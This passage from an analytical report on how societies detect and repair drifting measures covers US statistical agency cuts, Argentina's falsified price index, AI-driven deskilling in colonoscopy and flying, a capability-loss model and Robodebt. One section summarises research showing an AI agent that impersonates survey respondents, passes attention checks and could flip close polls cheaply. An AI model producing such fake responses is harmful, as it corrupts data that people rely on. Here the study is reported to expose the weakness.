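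Statisticians can remove some of this bias by giving more weight to groups that answer less often. The difference between respondents and nonrespondents may also shrink as ordinary households increasingly stop answering. BLS cautions that response rates are a poor guide to bias. The studies that GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none covered the years after 2021.

BLS met its accuracy goals for the jobs report in every year from 2020 to 2025, though it temporarily lowered one of them during the pandemic. In April 2025 it also relaxed the precision requirement for the household survey, raising the monthly change in the unemployment rate that should be statistically significant from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Someone who tracked only whether BLS meets its goals would miss this loss.

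BLS and the Census Bureau each lost about a fifth of their staff between the 2024 fiscal year and July 2026. The federal workforce shrank by 10.3% during 2025, according to the Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). The periods differ, but the statistical agencies seem to have lost a larger share of their staff than the government as a whole. Most of them have kept to their release schedules, and seven have started hiring again. Part of the decline began long before the present administration, since Pierson and colleagues found that the budgets of nine agencies lost 19% of their purchasing power between 2009 and 2026.

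The National Center for Education Statistics is the extreme case. The government dismissed all but three of the center's roughly 100 staff in March 2025. In 2026 the center updated only 17 of the 702 indicators behind its yearly report to Congress (Sparks, 2026, *Education Data Collection Has Cratered Under Trump. Can It Be Rebuilt?*). The latest figures on school crime and on the number of pupils per teacher date from 2022. The report missed its deadline in 2025 but came out on time in May 2026, so a measure of punctuality would have shown an improvement.

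Britain shows that a decline in survey data can be reversed. The UK's Labour Force Survey, the source of its unemployment rate, received about 44,000 responses in the third quarter of 2023. By the last quarter of 2025 it received 77,927, still 6,135 fewer than in the same quarter of 2019. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) cites these figures from the Office for National Statistics. The office still labels the results "in development" and advises people to use them alongside payroll tax records and counts of benefit claimants. The Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026) describes similar disruption to UK price statistics. British policymakers had poor data for several years, but the office told them about the problems with the labour figures.

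### Losing independence without losing data

A survey with a low response rate can still contradict the government. *Trust in Numbers*, published in early 2026 by the economics newsletter stayathomemacro, concluded that nobody was manipulating US economic statistics and that the real problem was underinvestment. Twelve of the 14 data users and experts GAO interviewed agreed that the jobs report was accurate enough to guide policy.

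A statistical agency's independence depends on who decides what it publishes and on what happens to them when the figures are unwelcome. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the numbers were "rigged". He also complained that BLS had overstated earlier job growth by about 818,000.

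That last figure came from BLS. Once a year, the agency compares its employer survey, which covers about 26% of jobs, with unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97%. Employers file those records for another purpose, so they are a largely independent measure, although BLS staff make the comparison. For July 2023, BLS first reported 187,000 new jobs. Late survey answers changed this to 157,000 and then 236,000, and two yearly comparisons lowered it to 184,000 and finally 148,000. These comparisons find and correct errors, but the president treated the result of one as proof of bad faith.

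McEntarfer's successors will know that an unwelcome revision can end a career. This could influence their choices about methods and timing even if nobody fabricates a number, and that influence would not show up in response rates or staff counts.

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to put a price on the dismissal. They used an index based on the number of newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy. It averaged 251 in the week before and 378 in the week after, a rise of 127 points. They took off 8 points for the effect of the large revisions. They then kept only 18.6% of the remainder, because that was the share of news articles mentioning uncertainty that also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS. This left 22 points. Earlier research had linked a 90-point rise lasting a month to a 1.1% fall in industrial production, so a 22-point rise lasting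 a week would imply a loss of

(22/90) × 1.1% × (12/52) ≈ 0.06%

of GDP, or about $19 billion. The yearly budget of BLS is $704 million, and the paper concludes that trust in its statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of that budget.

The estimate is rough, and attributing more of the rise to the dismissal changes the loss to $73 billion. The calculation applies an effect on industrial production to the whole economy. It also compares the cost of one episode with a full year's budget, so it does not show that an extra dollar for BLS would return $25. Groshen is also a former head of BLS. The paper still makes it plausible that an attack on the independence of statistics can be expensive before anyone alters the figures.

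The American Community Survey, the most detailed yearly survey of US residents, has been delayed and has lost independence. The Census Bureau used to add small random errors to some published figures so that nobody could identify the people behind them, but the Commerce Department banned this in June 2026. The bureau can now protect privacy only by merging categories or leaving figures out, which could remove much of the detail about small places and groups. Pierson and colleagues argue that the order appears to undermine federal rules that leave such decisions to the statistical agencies.

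The bureau then had to rework the 2025 data and published the first batch at the end of October 2026, about six weeks late. Talking Points Memo, a news site, reported in November that the next release, normally due in December, was listed only as "TBD". The survey's longtime head left on 13 November. Some of the site's anonymous sources said she had clashed with political appointees over the order, and others described more general tension.

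### Which data a society can afford to lose

In 2025 the Trump administration ended at least nine federal datasets, according to a watchdog group cited in WLRN's *The Trump administration's 'war on measurement' is scrubbing consequential data for Floridians*. Officials called the data "redundant," "costly" and "politicized." Most federal datasets remain intact.

Some of the criticism behind the cuts is fair. Amber Northern, whom the Education Department brought in to review its research, criticised the education statistics agency for outdated collections and slow results. The American Statistical Association opposed the cuts but wants a complete overhaul, and two of its researchers told Sparks that restoring the old budget and staff would do little to fix the system. Of the 74 education collections and tools that the association tracks, 25 are inactive. Another 22 had finished by early 2025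 with no plans to continue them, so they shouldn't be counted as losses. Some agencies have also expanded their work. The Energy Information Administration now plans to survey manufacturers' energy use every year instead of every four years.

A dataset is redundant if another independent measure of the same goal survives, covers the same people and would catch the same problems. Ending one of three independent surveys of school crime would hardly affect anyone's ability to notice drift, but ending the only one would weaken it, even if that survey was slow and badly run. Counting cancelled datasets gives both losses equal weight. A better indicator would be the number of important proxies that no longer have any independent measure to check them against.

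The administration announced that it would end the Agriculture Department's yearly survey of hunger, and a 2025 law made deep cuts to food assistance. The government will still count how many people receive assistance, since it needs those records to pay them. But that number falls when the rules become stricter, whether or not fewer people are hungry. Without a survey, an official could present the fall as progress. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an institute that opposes the cuts, warns in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* that missing data could hide their effects in this way. Some health surveys include similar questions about food, so the loss may be only partial.

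### Survey answers from language models

Artificial intelligence can leave a society with plenty of data but little that is independent. Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a consistent, invented person. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reported that it passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to screen out careless or automated answers. He calculated that adding 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

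A few false answers can reverse the result of a close poll. If a poll of 1,000 people splits 510 to 490, 21 false answers for the trailing side would reverse the lead. Westwood showed that this kind of fraud is possible, but not how often it happens.

Real participants also use language models. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on a popular research platform, and 34% said they had used a model to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers also found that answers written by models were more alike than those written by people.

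Official surveys are less exposed to AI-generated responses. The Census Bureau chooses which addresses to approach, and its interviewers speak to the household in person or by phone. But it plans to add an online form to the household employment survey in 2027, hoping to raise the response rate. Strangers could not flood the survey without an invitation, though a busy household could still have an AI model fill in the form, which would raise the response rate even if the answers were wrong.

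Some researchers replace respondents with a language model, which they give a description of a person and ask to answer as that person would. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies comparing real Americans with "digital twins", models given detailed information about each person. The twins matched people's answers with about 75% accuracy, but models given only basic demographics did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2. Such twins may be useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it.

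They are much less useful for noticing drift. A model learns about people from things they wrote or said in the past, so it has no way to know that claimants at the benefits agency began to go hungry last month. Its mistakes also repeat from one simulated person to the next. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers contain only as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

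independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 simulated answers are worth about 99 independent ones. An agency that replaced its household survey with simulated claimants could report a far larger sample and know much less.

### Whether new measurement is cheap enough

An optimist could reply that independent measurement has never been easier. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating with equipment that fitted in a car. Martínez used images from satellites already in orbit. Payroll records and shop websites contain information that statisticians once had to collect by hand, and AI can help process it. If so, the decline of the household survey might not be alarming, because newer methods can replace it.

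This argument works well for things that leave a physical or financial trace, such as exhaust fumes, prices and payrolls. It is weaker for hunger, or for whether a benefits claimant has given up, because finding out usually means asking people. Administrative records also tend to belong to the institution being evaluated. The benefits agency has a record of every claim it has closed, but those records have the same defects as the ten-day share.

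New measures also usually need old ones to calibrate them. Martínez could interpret the lights only because he had democracies' GDP figures, which he considered more trustworthy. Unemployment insurance records give BLS a nearly complete count of jobs, but the count arrives many months after the survey's first estimate. BLS has also had trouble matching those records to survey answers, which is one reason it has not published its own analyses of bias in the employer survey.

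In early 2026, the research firm SSRS surveyed more than 500 people who work with federal data, and 93% said that changes in federal statistics had affected their work. Pierson and colleagues report that many had turned to older data, private sources or statistical models, and that they overwhelmingly called these substitutes inadequate. These users depend on the old statistics, so they may be quick to find fault with alternatives. Still, cheap new measures seem to work best as a supplement to official surveys, and ending a survey would be risky until its replacement has run beside it for some years.

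### Argentina's price index

Argentina is a test case for this sign because the outcome is known. In early 2007 the government took control of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics agency, and removed the statistician in charge of the index. For most of the following years, official inflation was around 10%, while private estimates were often above 20%. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because payments on some of its debt rose with the official index.

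Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he showed that online inflation roughly matched the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but was nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. The match in the other four countries gave him reason to trust the method.

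In 2011 Argentina's government began fining economists up to 500,000 pesos for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, responded by publishing an average of the private estimates each month. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) found that Argentine households took the official figures into account but adjusted for their bias.

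In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the index and rebuilt it. INDEC referred people to the indexes of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis until it published its new index in June 2016. The fund lifted its censure that November, more than nine years after the takeover.

The false index had also distorted other statistics. A price index that is too low lowers the poverty line, so fewer people count as poor. The official poverty rate was 4.7% in the first half of 2013, after which the agency stopped publishing it. The rebuilt agency's first figure, for the second quarter of 2016, was 32.2%. A recession and a change of method account for some of the difference.

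In Argentina, this sign would have given an early warning. Outsiders could see the takeover in 2007, and the fines of 2011 showed that the government was also trying to suppress the remaining independent measures. The warning was correct if it predicts a fault that remains unrepaired two years after people establish it, but false if it predicts a permanent loss of correction capacity. The case can't show how often such warnings are right, since Argentina is well known because its data went so wrong.

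Losing independent data should mainly make drift harder to notice, but Argentina's failure was in correcting it. Economists noticed within months that the index was false and had a fair idea of how far off it was. The people with the power to repair it benefited from leaving it alone, and this changed only when they lost an election. Independent measures could not force a correction, but they kept the official figures in dispute and gave people an alternative to use while INDEC rebuilt the index. Inflation is also unusually easy for the public to check because everyone buys food, whereas very few people could check a national literacy rate from their own experience.

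## Fewer people able to do the delegated work

Argentina could rebuild its price index within months probably partly because many economists still knew how to compile one. The work would have taken longer if a machine had compiled the index for twenty years and the people who understood it had retired.

A delegated task is one that people once did and an automated system now mainly does. This sign is measured by how many people can still do the task unaided to a stated standard, and how long it would take to train more. At the benefits agency, the standard might be to decide 95 out of 100 test claims as an appeal tribunal would.

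The two parts interact, because able people train the others. Suppose the agency needs 400 caseworkers to decide claims by hand, and each able caseworker can train two newcomers in a year. If 50 able people remain, there will be 150 after one year and 450 after two. If only 5 remain, the agency needs four years. In general, growing from *S* people to *N* takes about

τ ln(*N*/*S*) / ln(1 + *k*)

years, where τ is the length of the training in years and *k* is the number of newcomers each person trains at a time. If nobody is left, the formula gives no answer, and the agency has to reconstruct the work from manuals or hire people from elsewhere.

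### Job titles, AI use and long division

Staff lists are a poor guide to how many people can still do the delegated work. An agency's list may include hundreds of "caseworkers" who approve whatever the system proposes, and it leaves out any retired colleague who could still decide a claim by hand.

The number of people who use AI is also a poor indicator of how many can still do the work themselves. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense. A programmer who could have written the code and would notice if it were wrong still counts as able to do the work.

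People can also give up some skills safely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, set out the usual argument that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. But they think language models could erode a much broader set of abilities, including critical reasoning and judgement. The models are not yet reliable across all of these, and people need the same abilities to evaluate a model's output.

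A society can lose a skill without becoming less able to correct proxy drift if nobody needs that skill to find a fault or to keep a service running during a repair. Long division is one such skill, since anyone can check an answer by multiplying back or borrowing another calculator. But an agency that delegates decisions on benefits claims still needs people who can make them, both to find faults and to keep the service running during a repair.

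The number of people able to do the work can also fall for harmless reasons. If the government replaces a complicated benefit with a flat payment, fewer people will be able to apply the old rules, but that skill will no longer be needed.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge one another by the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

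*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The paper compares 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

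Something other than lost skill could explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so both the workload and the mix of patients may have changed. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's change could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

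*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Norway that found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

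| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 falls below that interval, so the Norwegian data make a lasting loss of that size unlikely. But the studies counted different things, so a decline confined to very small growths could appear in the Polish figures and not in the Norwegian ones.

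Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. Budzyń and colleagues had suspected that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it.

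In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection without it did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, called the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

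If the Polish result is real, it also affects measurements of AI's benefit. Among colonoscopies from the same months, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures are below the 28.4% the same doctors achieved before they had the tool. If the comparison group in a trial is doctors who already work with AI, the trial's results could therefore include, as a benefit of the tool, a partial recovery from a loss the tool caused.

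### Pilots and students

People can lose the skills for different parts of a job at different speeds. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at three levels of automation. In the most demanding condition, pilots flew by hand from raw instrument data. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error, such as straying from the correct speed, altitude or course.

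Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They were worse at cognitive tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. This weakness is more worrying for correcting drift, because diagnosing a fault is cognitive work. But the sample was small, and we can't tell from comparing levels of automation how well the same pilots would have done ten years earlier.

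People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the difference. Because the comparison is with other students, it measures how much less the first group learned, not whether anyone forgot what they already knew.

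Most of the endoscopy evidence doesn't cover this route, because the doctors studied had not trained with AI from the start. The Polish doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and even the less experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

A failure to train newcomers would also give the longest warning. If 4% of the caseworkers who can decide claims by hand leave the agency each year and no newcomer learns to do it, their number halves in about 17 years. The agency could detect the problem in the first year by counting how many trainees pass an unaided test.

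### A model of lost capability

Park and colleagues propose a mathematical model of how people lose a skill to a machine. Let *H* be human capability at a task, from 0 to 1, and let *D* be the share of the task that people delegate. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part of the right-hand side is learning, and the part after the minus sign is forgetting:

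- **α** is the learning rate.
- **(*H* + ε)** makes learning depend on existing skill. The small number ε, which the paper usually sets at 0.01, allows some learning to start from nothing.
- **(1 − *H*)** slows learning as people approach mastery.
- **(1 − *D*)** limits practice to the share of the task that people still do themselves.
- **β*HD*** is the loss through disuse, with a forgetting rate β. People lose more when they have more to lose and when they delegate more.

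Park and colleagues justify the *H* in the learning term by pointing to how one person learns, since nobody can learn calculus without algebra. For a whole society, the supply of teachers is perhaps a better reason, because an agency with 5 able caseworkers trains new ones more slowly than one with 50.

The equation implies that relearning starts slowly when capability is low. Suppose people stop delegating altogether, so that *D* = 0. At *H* = 0.5, capability grows at a rate of

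α × 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255α

and at *H* = 0.05, it grows at

α × 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.057α

Relearning is therefore about 4.5 times slower at the lower level. Partial delegation can also greatly reduce capability. With the paper's baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, capability settles at about 0.41 if people steadily delegate half of the task, and below 0.01 if they delegate 80%.

A second equation describes how delegation itself changes:

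d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D̄*]

Here *K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the machine is better than they are (at a rate set by γ) and when others around them delegate (δ times *D̄*, the average share). As long as *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes, one where people keep the full skill and delegate nothing, and one where they have no skill and delegate everything.

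Park and colleagues call the second outcome practically irreversible and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The capability equation does not support this at the baseline values. Under full delegation, capability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in about 77 time units, and once people stop delegating, it recovers in about 55. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 units for recovery from 0 to 0.5, but solving the equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability returns.

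The trap is hard to leave because of the second equation. When people are much worse at a task than the machine, they have little reason to take it back, so they never start the practice that would restore their skill.

### How well the model fits its evidence

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate in four fields, each from a single observed decline:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / *t*

For the Polish endoscopists, a 21% relative decline over 12 weeks gives a β of about 0.02 per week. Any decline would give some value of β, so the fit doesn't support the model and, according to the paper itself, leaves nothing to test. The formula also omits learning, even though the Polish doctors performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it became available.

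If the loss continued at the estimated 0.02 per week for a year, about 35% of the original capability would remain, and the doctors' detection rate would be around 10%. Okumura and colleagues, however, saw no decline in three years. In the full model, learning would slow the fall, so the predicted drop could be smaller, but the estimate of β would then have to change too.

The aviation estimate has a further problem, because Park and colleagues report that 38% of pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator and treat this as a 38% loss of average capability. They attribute the figure to *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler's study of what pilots think about while using automation, rather than to the study of manual flying skills.

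A failure rate can be much larger than the loss of skill behind it. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 70, and pilots' scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. About 2% of them fail. If the average falls to 71.5, about 38% fail, even though the average score is only 11% lower.

The model's main statistical test uses 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school assessment, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues use each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation, *D*. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation. It does better than two simpler models with 16 and 30 parameters on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

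But the share of people online doesn't measure how much mathematics pupils hand over to machines. Any other factor that varies between countries in the same way would fit the data about as well. National income is an obvious candidate, since a poorer country such as Indonesia had little internet in 2003 and more room to improve its schools. The OECD average fell by 28 points, 17 of them after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot establish a cause.

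The claim that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. Average capability ended at 0.59 when AI performance relative to experts (*K*) was 0.85, and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. In the equations without random noise, the state in which people keep their skill remains stable until *K* = 1. The threshold also moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers changed other settings, and they describe it as an untested hypothesis.

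GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 on the paper's benchmark average in March 2023. The paper's simulation provides no estimate of lead time, or of when a collapse should have followed that score, because its time steps have no fixed length in weeks or years.

The model is more useful for suggesting what to measure. It assumes that practice preserves skill, so a machine that rarely fails can leave people less prepared than one that fails more often. In the simulation with *K* at 0.90, capability ended at 0.13 when the AI never failed and at 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do 20% of their work without AI raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still lost more than two-thirds of the full skill. The paper also recommends watching skill data for critical slowing down, but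 someone would first have to collect those data.

### Testing people without the machine

The most direct way to count the people who can do the work is to test a random sample of practitioners with the system switched off. An outside body could give sampled caseworkers old claims with known correct decisions and record how many reach the standard. If 70% of the sample pass and the agency has 3,000 caseworkers, about 2,100 of them can do the work.

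Testing everyone on the same set of claims would avoid a weakness of the colonoscopy studies, whose patients differed between periods, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 70 out of 100 people pass, the true share could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Two yearly tests of 100 people each would reveal only a fall of more than about 13 percentage points. With 400 people in each test, a fall of about 6 points would be detectable.

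The test should also include the skills that fade first. The pilots who controlled the aircraft well but lost track of its position would have done well in a test of handling alone. At the agency, testers could give people claims that the system had decided wrongly and ask them to work out which rule caused the errors.

People may do badly on a surprise test because they are out of practice, even if they haven't lost the skill. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that the Polish decline was temporary, the doctors would have done better after a few weeks without AI. Testers could examine people once without warning and again after a short refresher. The first score would show how the agency would cope if the system failed overnight, and the second would show whether it could run the service by hand during a months-long repair.

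Managers who knew in advance who would take the test could train only those people. Selecting people at random and changing the claims every year make this harder. Testing should also start before the agency delegates the task, because otherwise nobody will know what a normal score was.

### Planted errors

Many delegated tasks still have a human reviewer who is supposed to stop bad decisions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending these reviewers examples they ought to flag, to see whether they flag them or only rubber-stamp them.

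At the agency, testers would slip wrong decisions into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers approved one, the testers would withdraw it before it reached a claimant. The agency can also use the share of planted errors caught to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and flag 30 real ones in a month, about 50 real errors probably reached them and 20 went unnoticed. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Testers also need to track how often reviewers flag correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

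A reviewer who misses an error may have lost the skill to catch it or may not be using that skill. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong output, and give the example of a programmer who defers to insecure code despite having the expertise to reject it. Testing reviewers without the system can distinguish these cases. If they decide the claims correctly by themselves but approve the system's mistakes, more training is unlikely to help much. They may need more time for each case, or managers who do not punish them for slowing down. If they also fail the unaided test, the agency is short of able people.

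A commenter under the post pointed out that planted errors tend to be of kinds someone expected, so they are a poor test of whether reviewers can catch unfamiliar faults. The commenter added that the method misses failures caused by an institution's incentives, which can happen even when the reviewers are good. Managers may ignore a warning because they fear liability, or take a very long time to act on a correct one.

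### Whether AI tutors could restore the skill

A shortage of able people would matter less if AI could train new ones quickly, and there is some evidence for this. The hint-giving version of GPT-4 did not lower students' exam scores, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they used AI, though the gain did not clearly last. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it, but it was a retrospective study of only six endoscopists.

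A tutor can explain things faster, but some skills require a lot of real cases. Pedersen and colleagues cite research estimating that adequate detection takes experience of 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. Simulated patients might replace some of these. AI could probably shorten training for benefits claims a great deal, because old files provide plenty of practice.

The greater difficulty is that a tutor may have the same fault its students are supposed to find. If the agency builds the tutor from the system's past decisions, it will teach the missing-document rule as correct, and newcomers will learn to reject the same eligible people. To check the tutor, the agency needs decisions that did not come from the system and at least a few people who already know the work. AI tutoring therefore makes it safer for an agency to have 50 able caseworkers instead of 400, but it helps much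 less if the agency has none.

The agency also has to want to train people for work that a machine already does. To measure how long training takes, it could train ten newcomers each year with the best tutor available and record how many months they need to reach the standard unaided.

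## Failed reforms and slower repair of known faults

An agency with skilled caseworkers and a good household survey can still leave a widely known fault uncorrected for years. Failed reforms are an ambiguous sign of this problem because some reforms fail for healthy reasons.

A failed reform is more worrying when people who benefit from the proxy blocked a sound plan than when the plan failed on its merits. Suppose a benefits agency judges itself by the share of claims it closes within ten days, and a member of parliament proposes that three caseworkers decide each claim by hand instead. If parliament votes the plan down because the ministry works out that claimants would wait a year for their money, it is still correcting proxies sensibly. The warning sign would be a sound plan that the minister dropped after lobbying by the agency's managers, whose bonuses depend on the ten-day share. Roughly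 the same thing kept Argentina's false price index in place.

A reform can also be adopted without fixing the fault. The agency might open an Office of Claimant Outcomes and still reject claims on the ninth day if a document is missing. Or the ministry might replace the ten-day share with another proxy that can drift, such as the share of decisions that nobody appeals, which the agency could raise by making appeals harder.

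### Reforms that change only appearances

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012) argue in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* that many reforms in developing countries bring no lasting improvement because governments change how their policies and organisations look but not what they do. They call this isomorphic mimicry, a term that recalls harmless animals that survive by looking like dangerous ones. An organisation that looks right keeps receiving money and approval, so its officials have little reason to make it work, and its ability to do its job stagnates.

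*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a second way that reforms fail. Donors and governments often place highly unrealistic expectations on a young institution, which undercuts local learning and deprives the reform of the legitimacy and political support it needs.

Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* quotes Andrews and his co-authors on why nobody stops this. They write that donors find it more attractive to measure success by the money spent or the "reform" undertaken. The number of reforms becomes a proxy for better government, and it drifts as other proxies do.

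Copying an institution's form can be a sincere first step towards reform. A country that wants working auditors probably has to set up an audit office first, and an office that opened last year may need more time. To tell whether the reform worked, someone has to check later whether the original fault is gone.

### Repair time as a better measure

A count of failed reforms can make a society that has repaired nothing look healthier than one that has repaired some of its faults. Suppose two societies each know of ten faults. In the first, people attempt 12 reforms, of which 8 fail and 4 each repair a fault. In the second, nobody attempts any reforms. The count is 8 for the first society and 0 for the second.

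Repair time, measured from the first credible report of a fault to its repair, avoids this mistake because it keeps increasing if a reform fails, changes only appearances, or is never tried. Rising repair times also mean that the recovery rate is falling, which can be an early sign of a tipping point. But repair time, like a count of failed reforms, misses faults that nobody reports.

The calculation has a trap, because some faults are always unfinished business. Suppose an auditor has followed ten faults for 24 months each. The agency repaired four of them, after 6, 9, 12 and 15 months, and the other six are still open. The average for the repaired faults is

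(6 + 9 + 12 + 15) / 4 = 10.5 months

The agency could publish this figure honestly and still mislead readers into thinking that a fault usually lasts less than a year. Six of the ten faults remain unrepaired after 24 months. The median repair time, by which half of the faults are repaired, is therefore more than 24 months, but nobody can yet tell how much more.

The average for finished repairs can also make useful work look like a decline. If the agency repairs one of the old faults in month 30, the average rises from 10.5 to 14.4 months. If the agency abandons all six, the average stays at 10.5.

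A better estimate includes the time that the open faults have lasted so far. The four repaired faults were open for 42 months in total and the other six for 144, which makes 186 months. The repair rate is therefore 4/186, or about 0.0215 per fault per month. If that rate is constant, the median repair time is

ln(2) / 0.0215 ≈ 32 months

The true median could be longer, since agencies probably repair the easy faults first. They repaired nothing between months 15 and 24, but this is weak evidence of that pattern, because the constant rate predicts only about one repair in that time.

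People report faults at different times, so some open faults will be new. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients join a trial late, accounts for this without guessing what will happen to the new faults. At each repair, it multiplies the estimated share of faults still open by the fraction of faults under observation that remained open. Suppose two of the six open faults are only 10 months old. The share still open falls to 90% at month 6 and 80% at month 9. At month 12 the auditor is observing only six faults of that age, and one repair reduces the share to 80% × 5/6 = 67%. At month 15 another repair reduces it to 67% × 4/5 = 53%. The share is still above 50%, so the median repair time can't be estimated yet.

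An agency under pressure to shorten its repair times could declare a fault repaired on the day it issues new guidance. Someone outside the agency should therefore decide when a fault counts as repaired, preferably using an independent measure of the goal. Deciding when to start counting the repair time can be just as contentious.

### Robodebt

Australian officials had written advice about the central fault of the Robodebt scheme before it began, but the government took about five years to abandon the scheme. A royal commission later reconstructed what happened using evidence from 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

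Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and the law bases their payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, also received yearly income figures from the tax office. Before Robodebt, when the tax office figure differed greatly from what a recipient had reported, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

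Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible. It asked recipients to explain them online, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If someone did not reply or could not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the income their employer had reported evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then demanded repayment of any benefits that this averaged income would have ruled out, often with a 10% penalty.

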